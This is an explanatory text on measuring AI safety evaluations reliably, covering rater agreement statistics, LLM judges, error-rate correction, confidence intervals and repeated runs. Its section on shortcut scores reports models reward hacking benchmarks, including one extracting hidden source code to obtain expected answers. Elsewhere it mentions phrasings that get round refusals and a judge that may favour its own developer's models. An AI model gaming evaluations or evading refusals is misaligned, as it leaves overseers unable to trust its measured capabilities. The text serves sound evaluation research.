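The developer in the invented example could check its judge by having two people label the same 400 responses. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, though most readers would stop worrying about the scoring if the two people agreed with each other and with the judge. In Caban's example, a program plays the user in a test but doesn't talk like the real people it stands for. All the raters see the same unrealistic conversations, so they can agree perfectly on scores that don't describe conversations with real users.

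How much this matters depends on what "unsafe" means in the claim. If it means "what trained people would call unsafe under this rubric", then agreement among enough of those people shows that the scores are correct, because their judgment defines what counts as unsafe. If it means that a response would help someone make a poison, two raters could agree and a chemist could show that both are wrong. Claims about the most severe harms need the second meaning. For claims about insults or flattery, something closer to the first is probably enough.

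### Rubrics, training and adjudication

A rubric is a rater's written instructions on what to look for. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote one for chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Its seven yes-or-no questions include whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. They consulted psychologists and psychiatrists, tried the questions on three cases kept out of the main study, and refined the definitions that produced poor agreement. They suspect that an earlier mental-health study found very little agreement between LLM judges and people because it used broad criteria and a ten-point scale.

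Editing a rubric only to increase agreement between raters can make the scores less valid. People agree most easily about surface features of a text, so the team may end up replacing "would this help someone do harm?" with "does this contain numbered steps?"

Training raters works best when the right answers are known. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared answers to factual questions with reference answers. They first studied model examples and did 350 pilot tasks, with quality control on every task, and had to reach 80% accuracy before starting the real work. Safety raters often have no answer key, so they are trained to match the trainers' own verdicts, which can pass the trainers' mistakes on to every rater.

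The two raters in the psychosis study worked separately, then went through their disagreements together and chose one label for each. This step, called adjudication, can't catch a mistake that both raters made, because nobody looks again at the cases on which they agreed.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose the developer's two raters label the 400 responses as follows.

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe |
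|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 376 | 8 |
| First rater: unsafe | 12 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 380 of 400 responses, or 95%, but someone who marked every response safe without reading any would agree with the second rater even more often, 97% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

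κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The first rater marks 4% of responses unsafe and the second marks 3%. By chance they would both say "safe" 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.12% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.9324. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26, compared with 0 for the rater who read nothing.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

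α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.05. Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all 800 labels among the responses. Since 28 of the 800 are "unsafe", Dₑ is 2 × 28 × 772 / (800 × 799), or about 0.068, and alpha is also about 0.26. The two statistics are nearly equal here but suit different designs. According to Caban, Cohen's kappa is for the same two raters labelling every item. Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic, is for a panel whose members rotate, with a constant number of ratings per item. Alpha can handle missing labels, varying numbers of raters, and graded scales, on which a gap between 1 and 5 should count for more than a gap between 4 and 5.

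Kappa is so low because unsafe responses are rare. The raters would agree on 93% of responses by chance, so they could improve on that by less than 7 percentage points, and they improved on it by less than 2. If about half the responses had been unsafe and the raters had still disagreed on 20, ten each way, kappa would have been 0.90. So it would be unfair to conclude from 0.26 alone that the raters were careless. The 95% agreement is more misleading, because both raters flagged only 4 of the 24 responses that at least one of them flagged, which is poor for a test meant to find unsafe responses.

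Correlation can't replace either statistic. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores everything a little lower than people do. Its scores could have a 0.95 correlation with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45. A constant shift like that doesn't change how models rank, but it would invalidate a claim that a model's rate is 2%.

There is no agreed pass mark. Many papers use a 1977 scale on which a kappa above about 0.6 counts as "substantial" agreement, though Caban objects that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and shouldn't be treated as authoritative for AI judges. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where scores are used to decide deployment. With as few unsafe labels as in the example, the two raters could disagree on only about 5 of the 400 responses and still reach 0.80. Instead of accepting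 a lower alpha, the developer could have its raters also label a second set with more unsafe responses, perhaps from a model with less safety training.

Many evaluators don't report anything that such a standard could be applied to. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them gave no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

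### One judge in six languages

Rare labels have the same effect on automated judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 queries involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, self-harm and crime. They translated the queries and answers from English into five other languages and gave every version to six judges. Translation should not change whether an answer is safe, so a reliable judge should give all six versions the same label.

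On the advice queries, the judge Command-A's safety labels had 98.67% overlap across languages but an alpha of 0.09. It labeled nearly every answer safe, and when it labeled one unsafe, it seldom did so in the other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 80.04% overlap but an alpha of 0.58, because it used both labels often. Anyone choosing between them by percent agreement would have picked Command-A. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, gave all of them the same safety label, so its overlap was 100% and its alpha was undefined.

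The judges also disagreed with each other. For the English advice queries, alpha across the six judges was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.60 for violence and crime. Some of the disagreement was over the rule itself, since Haiku marked most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it. Judges also applied their own criteria inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

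Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, so their results can't show which judge was right. Haiku may have been correct about every piece of financial advice. To find out, someone would have to decide whether "unsafe" covers sound advice from a chatbot, then ask financial regulators or advisers to label a sample.

### How closely judges match people

Two other studies did collect human labels. In the psychosis study, four models answered 16 messages, and three judges applied the seven questions to the 64 responses. Reese and colleagues also took the three judges' majority vote, which they call a jury. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or posing as a person. It compared its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with human annotators twice.

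| Study | What people labelled | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 64 responses, seven questions each | 0.80 | 0.74 for the jury, 0.75 for the best single judge |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 responses | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 responses | 0.73 | 0.65 |

These judges' scores are fairly close to people's. The psychosis comparison slightly favors the jury because it uses a consensus label, which should be less noisy than one person's label. Adding judges didn't help there either, because the other two (0.68 and 0.56) agreed with people less than the best one did.

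Agreement also varies widely between criteria within each rubric, which the overall figures don't show. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. In the second EUDAIMONIA check, the judge matched people almost perfectly on invented personal details (0.95) but only moderately on flattery (0.44), where two people agreed with each other at 0.76. Each criterion was checked on only 64 responses in one study and 20 in the other, so the exact values could easily change. Still, a developer whose judge does well overall shouldn't assume that it does well on the harm that matters most.

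The human raters in these studies may themselves be wrong. The raters in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so their agreement of 0.80 shows only that two laypeople read the rubric similarly. Clinicians with no part in the project could label the same 64 responses to test whether a psychiatrist would read it that way too. The EUDAIMONIA annotators belonged to the research group, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules reflect "normative choices that not everyone shares", so outsiders might agree with one another less.

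Huang and colleagues also re-scored the same responses with two judges from other companies. The rankings of models hardly changed (all correlations were at least 0.96), but the rates of rule-breaking did. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6, 29.3% according to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that the researchers had revised the rubric until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of it, and another judge may interpret the same wording differently. Claude Opus 4.6 may also favour the Claude Opus models. It was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, and about 4 percentage points of its extra leniency towards the Claude Opus models remain unexplained.

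Some researchers use human labels only to choose a judge. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) compared three candidate judges with two people on 50 answers and picked the one with the highest kappas, 0.57 and 0.61. The paper says it doesn't claim human-level reliability, which is sensible, particularly because the best of three judges on a small sample will tend to look slightly better than it is.

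### Measuring the judge's errors

To find out how often its judge is wrong, the developer needs labels it is prepared to treat as correct. Suppose experts review the 20 disputed responses, decide that 6 are unsafe, and accept as unsafe the 4 other responses that both raters flagged. That makes 10 unsafe responses. The judge flagged 8 responses, including 6 of these 10.

The judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses that it flags, is 0.60 (6 of 10). Its specificity, the share of safe responses that it passes, is 0.995 (388 of 390). Its kappa with the settled labels is 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement on the 1977 scale, even though the judge missed four of the ten unsafe responses. The sensitivity estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.83, because it is based on only 10 responses.

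Even the count of 10 unsafe responses may be too low, since nobody re-read the 376 responses that both people passed. If 4 of those were unsafe and the judge also missed them, the true rate of unsafe responses would be 3.5% and the judge's sensitivity would be 0.43. An expert could re-read a random 100 of the 376, but even if the expert found nothing, there could still be as many as 9 unsafe responses among the 376. It takes less work to plant responses that experts already know to be unsafe and count how many the raters catch, although planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones.

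### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Their usual correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges. Let θ be the true rate of unsafe responses, p the rate at which the judge flags them, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Flags come partly from unsafe responses that the judge catches and partly from safe ones that it flags by mistake:

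p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the invented example, this is (0.02 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.995 − 1), or about 2.5%. This has to match the experts' 10 in 400, because the error rates came from the same 400 responses. The formula is useful for responses that nobody has labelled. If the judge later flags 3% of 10,000 new responses, the corrected rate is about 4.2%, but it ranges from about 3% to 8% as the sensitivity varies across its interval.

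Specificity matters even more when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose nobody had labelled the 400 responses and the judge's specificity was 0.98 rather than 0.995. It would then wrongly flag 2% of safe responses, or 8 of 400 on average if all were safe. The formula gives (0.02 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0, so all 8 flags could be false alarms. With fewer than 8 flags, the estimate would be negative, which is impossible for a rate and means only that the judge makes too many errors to measure a rate this low.

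A specificity of 0.98 would be good for many purposes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. This was adequate there because similar pairs made up a large part of the calibration set. In the invented example, a judge with a specificity of 0.968 would flag about 13 of 400 safe responses.

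The correction has weaknesses of its own:

- When the denominator is close to zero, the judge hardly distinguishes safe from unsafe responses, and small errors in the inputs produce huge errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this case. When the denominator is exactly zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the flags carry no information about the true rate.
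- Many published ways of putting an interval around the corrected rate treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which does allow for uncertainty in both, performs poorly. The study of AI reviewers dealt with this by drawing new values of both error rates, and new samples of papers, 10,000 times.
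- The error rates have to stay the same from the labelled responses to the new ones. The study of AI reviewers had to assume this for 65,704 pairs on the strength of 164.

The last weakness is the most troublesome for a developer that wants to reuse old labels for a new model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which apologetic or wordy phrasing changed judges' safety verdicts. If the new model apologises more than the old one, the judge's sensitivity could fall without anyone noticing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative method, PPI++, that doesn't assume the judge's error rates carry over from one model to the next. It uses labelled responses from the model under test, so each new model needs new labels.

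Those labels take a lot of work to produce. To estimate a sensitivity near 0.60 to within 0.10, the developer needs about 92 unsafe responses. If 2.5% of responses are unsafe, it would have to label around 3,700 to find them, which is about 300 hours at five minutes each. Choosing carefully which responses to label would reduce this, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a method for dividing the labelling effort to make the final interval as short as possible.

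### Broken items

Even raters who follow the rubric perfectly can also produce wrong scores if the task is flawed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common faults, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous prompts, missing files, and scoring rules that require details the task never mentioned. Caban cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

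Running an agent that does nothing is a simple test of scoring, and safety evaluators could adapt it by giving the judge empty responses. An empty response contains nothing harmful, so the judge will probably pass it, even if a server error caused it. The evaluators therefore need a rule for responses that aren't really answers. In EUDAIMONIA, models sometimes continued the user's message instead of replying, and Huang and colleagues counted these cases as free of violations. Such cases made up 3.5% of the checks for GPT-6 Astra, whose overall violation rate was 19.2%. Excluding them would raise the rate only to about 19.9%, but the change would be larger if they were more common.

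A specialist can easily settle most disputes about whether an item is broken by attempting the task or reading the prompt, then deciding whether a correct response could have received the correct score. The evaluators should make that decision without knowing which models passed the item, or they will be tempted to find faults mainly in items their own model failed.

### Scores earned by shortcuts

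Sometimes an item works as intended but the model gets credit without doing what the item was meant to test, which evaluators call reward hacking. Reward hacking has had a large effect on the time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI capability. METR, an independent evaluator, defines the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

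The first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. The automatic scorer had presumably applied its rule consistently to every run, so measuring its reliability would not have revealed the problem. METR now flags suspicious runs with language models and keyword searches as well as by hand. Several people review each flagged run before anyone changes its score.

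Reviewing a model's runs doesn't always produce a usable score. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

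The right choice among the three depends on the claim. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for a claim about how much software work the model can do without cheating. It is less cautious for a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because it lowers the measured capability. A model that breaks into the scoring system has also shown some skill at breaking into systems, so a safety case that rests on inability should count such runs as evidence against the claim.

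The evaluators can often resolve a disputed run by closing the loophole, stating the rule clearly in the instructions and running the task again. If the model now succeeds without cheating, it had the intended skill all along, but if it fails, the first success was not evidence of that skill. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often models cheat, which is another reason to repeat the task with clearer rules before attributing the cheating entirely to the model.

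### The case for automated judges

The main reason to use an automated judge despite these faults is scale. The EUDAIMONIA evaluation needed 91,263 verdicts. At five minutes each, one person would have taken about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Two more automated judges then repeated almost all of the scoring. Without automated judges, the researchers could not have found out how much the rates depend on the judge.

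The other reason to use a model as a judge is consistency. A model doesn't get tired, and evaluators can fix its version and instructions and give it the same text again next year. Han and colleagues compared 54 language models with three trained people on 1,994 answers and placed 27 of the models in their top tier. Of those, 23 agreed with the people about as much as the people agreed with each other, and 4 agreed slightly more. This is good evidence that some models can judge factual answers against a reference, but much weaker evidence that they can judge safety, where there is usually no reference answer.

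Consistency is a disadvantage when the judge is wrong. Different people make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many responses. A single judge repeats its own mistakes throughout all 91,263 verdicts. (How much the result would change with other raters is a matter for the generalization inference.)

For most developers, it is sensible to have a judge score every response and have people label a random sample, plus every response the judge flags. To test whether this is good enough, a developer could have experts score a new set of responses in full, without seeing the judge's labels, and compare the decision based on the experts' scores with the decision based on the corrected judge scores. If the two decisions rarely differ across several models and kinds of harm, the experts' time is better spent on work other than scoring every response.

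### Disagreement that is not error

Kappa treats every disagreement as a failure, and adjudication removes it. Both make sense if each response has one correct label. If reasonable people differ over whether a joke is cruel or whether a chatbot should give financial advice, a single label hides a disagreement that readers would want to know about. A majority vote hides it too, and if the people who object always belong to the same minority, their objections will be hidden every time.

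Han and colleagues raise a related doubt about the four judges that agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. These judges might be more reliable, or they might be simplifying complicated judgments. The highest kappa, 0.813, was only slightly above the 0.801 between people, and agreement scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

The opposing view is that much disagreement is error, because raters misread responses, lose concentration and forget the rubric. A developer that called every dispute a difference in values could excuse almost any poor rating. That excuse clearly fails for some harms, such as nerve agents, because chemistry determines whether a set of instructions would produce one.

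Developers can separate the two kinds of disagreement with fairly little work. They can ask both raters to relabel the disputed responses some weeks later, without seeing their first labels, and to give a reason. A rater who changes the label probably made a slip. If both raters repeat their labels and cite different readings of the same rule, the rubric is ambiguous and needs rewriting. If they read the rule the same way and still disagree, more raters from different backgrounds should label those responses to show how common each view is and who holds it.

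In the invented example, 1% of the responses are unsafe if both raters must flag a response, and 6% if one flag is enough. The experts' figure of 2.5% is the right one if the 20 disputes were mostly slips or questions of fact. If the raters stand by their labels after a second look, the developer should report the whole range. A company with a 3% limit could not then say that the model had met it without also saying whose judgment it had used.

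## Whether the result holds for other prompts, runs and raters

Even with perfect scoring, the developer in the invented example would know only how its model answered 400 prompts on one occasion. The 2% figure could change if its staff wrote different prompts, ran the model again, or used another rater with an equally defensible reading of the rubric.

Testing specialists use the term "universe of generalization" for the full set of prompts, runs and raters that a claim covers. The 2% is an estimate of the average over that universe. The developer has to define the universe by deciding which changes would leave the test the same. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, treats this as a decision about substance rather than technique. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing the rubric leaves the test the same, but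 adding a criterion creates a different test. The developer also has to decide which harmful requests belong in the universe. If the claim covers French speakers, French requests belong, so the developer should test some.

### Whether harmful requests have a universe

Harmful requests can't be sampled at random the way a pollster samples voters from an electoral register, because there is no register of them. The most worrying requests come from people who search for wording that works, and test writers often keep the prompts that made earlier models fail. "The average over all harmful requests" may therefore not mean anything.

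In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators can give a meaning to the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get past a model's safeguards that succeed. They ask evaluators to write down a probabilistic threat model, which specifies the criteria for a successful attack, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as resources and information. The test prompts then represent that distribution, so the success rate estimates a definite quantity. The researchers compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate describes the participants, but a claim about future patients is an inference that requires a defined patient population.

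The opposing argument is that attackers don't draw requests from a distribution. Someone who wants instructions for a poison rewords the request whenever the model refuses, so the danger depends on the best attack that person can find, not the average one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that a model may have learned to refuse particular phrasings, which attackers can get around with the past tense, another language, an encoding or role play. If so, even a large sample of familiar phrasings is poor evidence of how the model will respond to new ones.

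Any average also depends on the weights chosen. Suppose all 8 unsafe responses came from 2 of the 40 underlying requests, 4 from each. The 2% rate gives every request equal weight. If half of all harmful requests were of those two kinds, the rate would be 20%.

| Position | What the developer could report | What it could not report |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can define a universe | "For requests written to the attached brief, we estimate that the model responds unsafely about 2% of the time", with an interval | A rate for attackers who adapt to the model |
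| Evaluators cannot define one | "The model responded unsafely to 8 of these 400 prompts. Five specialists then spent 40 hours looking for further failures and found three" | Any rate for prompts outside the set |

The two positions can be reconciled, because a written brief does define a universe of prompts, namely the requests that competent writers would produce from it. The developer can test how well it does so by giving the brief to several teams who don't see each other's prompts. The brief is good enough to generalize over if the teams' rates agree to within the margin of error, but not if one team gets 2% and another gets 15%. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly says that a finite set of items can support a bounded generalization when evaluators can defend how the items were generated, the sampling assumptions and the stated uncertainty.

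This still leaves out the attacker who adapts. For that claim the developer could sample attackers instead of prompts. It might recruit 30 people with a stated level of skill, give each of them a day, and count how many get what they want. If nobody succeeded, up to about 10% of such people might still be able to, so the evidence would be expensive and rather weak. But it would at least concern the right thing. (Whether test requests resemble what real users send is a matter for the extrapolation inference.)

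### An interval for 8 in 400

The calculations that follow assume a universe defined by a brief. If the 400 prompts were independent draws from it, a 95% interval around the 2% would run from about 1.0% to 3.9%. This uses Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. When there are no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails. With Wilson's interval, a company that observed a 2% failure rate could not be very confident that the true rate was within its 3% limit.

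However, the prompts are variations on only 40 requests, and a model that refuses one version of a request will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 400 prompts give about as much information as 108 independent ones. The wider interval runs from about 0.6% to 6.7%.

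Writing more variations of each request would hardly help. With 100 versions of each request instead of 10, the developer would have 4,000 prompts, but they would provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Writing 400 separate requests instead would give it 400 independent prompts. A safety report that gives only the total number of prompts can therefore make a test look much more precise than it is.

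The correlation of 0.3 is invented. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of correlation on a benchmark of easy questions, which come in families of four closely related versions, and found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. At 0.2, the developer's 400 prompts would give about as much information as 143 independent prompts, and the interval would be about 0.7% to 5.8%. But those questions have correct answers, and results on variations of a harmful request could easily be more strongly correlated, particularly if the variations only reword a template.

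Evaluators can avoid choosing a value of ρ by using a clustered bootstrap, as Kelly and colleagues did for most of their intervals. For the invented example, a computer would draw 40 groups at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and calculate the failure rate. It would repeat this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. The method needs failures in a reasonable number of groups. If all 8 came from two groups, about 13% of the draws would include neither group and give a rate of zero, so the interval would start at zero.

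### No failures at all

Even if the model had refused all 400 prompts, that would not justify the claim that it "never" helps with harmful requests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would have a 5% chance of getting through 400 independent prompts without a failure, because 0.9925⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So zero failures in 400 still allows a rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 unsafe responses a month at the million harmful requests a month assumed earlier.

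Dividing 3 by the number of independent prompts gives a quick estimate of the upper limit. Grouping raises the limit, and the developer can't estimate ρ without any failures. If the developer cautiously counted each of the 40 requests as one observation, the upper limit would be about 7%.

This method is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer would need about 300,000 independent prompts and no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines a series of claims, from weak to strong, that evaluators might make after a test with no failures. Public benchmarks, which have at most 2,100 prompts, are large enough to support all of these claims for failure rates around 1%. At 0.1% they are large enough for only the two weakest claims, and below that they can give only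 an upper limit on the failure rate.

To make a claim about something rarer, a developer needs other evidence, for example that a filter blocks the dangerous text whatever the model does. The developer could also search directly for failures, although that would produce examples rather than a failure rate.

### The same prompt, run again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks typically collect a single response to each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single responses misclassified 7.6% of prompts in tests of refusal, and recommends collecting at least three per prompt. It also looked at 454 cases in which a model complied at least once. In the median case,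 a user could expect compliance after two attempts. These cases are unrepresentative because the researchers selected them for having produced a failure, but they are the cases a persistent user would look for.

The 8 unsafe responses in the invented example could have two explanations. The model might always fail on 8 particular prompts and never on the other 392, or it might have a 2% chance of failing on each prompt. Each time the developer reran the test, it would see the same 8 failures in the first case and a different set, usually of 3 to 13 failures, in the second. One response per prompt can't distinguish these explanations, but a few repeated runs would.

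If the same 8 prompts fail every time, the developer can find out what they have in common and retrain the model or add a filter. If the failures are random, there is no particular weakness to repair, and anyone can get an unsafe response by asking often enough. An average can also hide a change from one pattern to the other. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of a model's word choice, the average success rate of single attacks hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts changed a great deal.

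Researchers at Princeton University have studied whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, get consistent results when they repeat a task. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) describes a study of 14 models with over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models. The agents attempted each of 165 research-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. For each task, the researchers calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

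Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models had low consistency, even when the researchers set the randomness of word choice to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can still change an answer. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

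The study used ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and left out deliberate attacks. Its results don't measure how consistently models refuse harmful requests, but they are a reason not to assume that a newer, more capable model will behave the same way twice.

### Right every time

Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, combines repeated runs with reworded prompts. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. The five best answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries.

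The stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four versions correctly in four runs each, which means 16 correct answers. If a model got a version right in c of 6 runs, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. One error in six runs cuts this chance from 1 to 1/3. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four versions. The top five models averaged 86% on this measure.

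Some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 counts as failure. If these models' errors had been spread evenly over all questions and runs, the average would have been about 60%. It was 86% because the errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Errors often clustered on one wording. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 errors in 108 runs, compared with 11 errors across the other three versions combined. An evaluator who happened to omit that version would have concluded that the models handled the problem well.

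Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't describe everyday use. Nearly all the tested models were released after the questions were written. This reduces the bias against those specific models, but it doesn't make the questions typical.

The same kind of score would be informative in a safety report. In the invented example, if the 8 unsafe responses belonged to 8 different requests, the model refused every version of 32 of the 40 requests (80%), but if they belonged to two requests, it refused every version of 38 (95%). The developer's "98% refused" is compatible with both. The share of requests that the model always refuses is probably more useful than the overall refusal rate to someone deciding whether a determined user could get help with a particular harm.

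### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the set.

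Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is how the model would answer the same questions if asked again. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it is also uncertain how much the result depends on which questions the writers happened to include. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. There can therefore be clear evidence that two models differ on a benchmark but only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions.

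This helps with the dispute over harmful requests. A developer that doubts whether any universe of such requests exists can still report the equivalent of benchmark accuracy, with an interval, for its 400 prompts, but only if it runs each prompt several times. It can't use that interval to draw conclusions about other prompts.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. In a simple version, statisticians adapt the Rasch model by treating the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution, which lets them estimate how much questions vary in general. The NIST team tried the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles and knowledge in several languages. The estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals.

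The method also separates variation between questions from variation within them, meaning inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about a small table of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Models answered a repeated table problem more consistently than a repeated logic problem, but the table problems differed more from one another. An evaluator who wanted a better estimate should therefore add questions for the table task, while more runs would help relatively more for the logic task.

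The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions when they have plenty of data. The developer in the example, with 8 failures and one run per prompt, has almost no way to check them and would do better to collect more responses before fitting an elaborate model. The three benchmarks also have answer keys, whereas in a safety test the rater adds another source of variation.

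### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory can estimate how much error comes from prompts, runs and raters in a single analysis, whereas classical test theory puts all error into one term. Evaluators can then see which source of error to reduce. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed the theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 book is the standard modern treatment.

The sources are called facets, and each contributes a variance component. Suppose a group of evaluators tests many models on the same prompts, several raters score every response, and the analysis gives these invented components:

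| Source of variation | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Models: real differences in how often they respond unsafely | 0.0020 |
| Raters: overall strictness, and extra strictness towards particular models | 0.0014 |
| Items: how provocative each prompt is, in general and for particular models | 0.12 |
| Residual: everything else, including run-to-run variation | 0.06 |

The components add up to about 0.183. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of unsafe responses, so this total corresponds to about 24% of responses being unsafe. This test is therefore harder than the developer's. At a rate of 2%, the components would total only about 0.02.

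The absolute error is the variance of the gap between a model's observed rate and its average over the whole universe. Each component shrinks as evaluators average over more of its source, so with n_i items and n_r raters it is:

absolute error = 0.0014/n_r + 0.12/n_i + 0.06/(n_i × n_r)

The dependability coefficient, Φ, is the share of variance in the observed rates that comes from real differences between models:

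Φ = 0.0020 / (0.0020 + absolute error)

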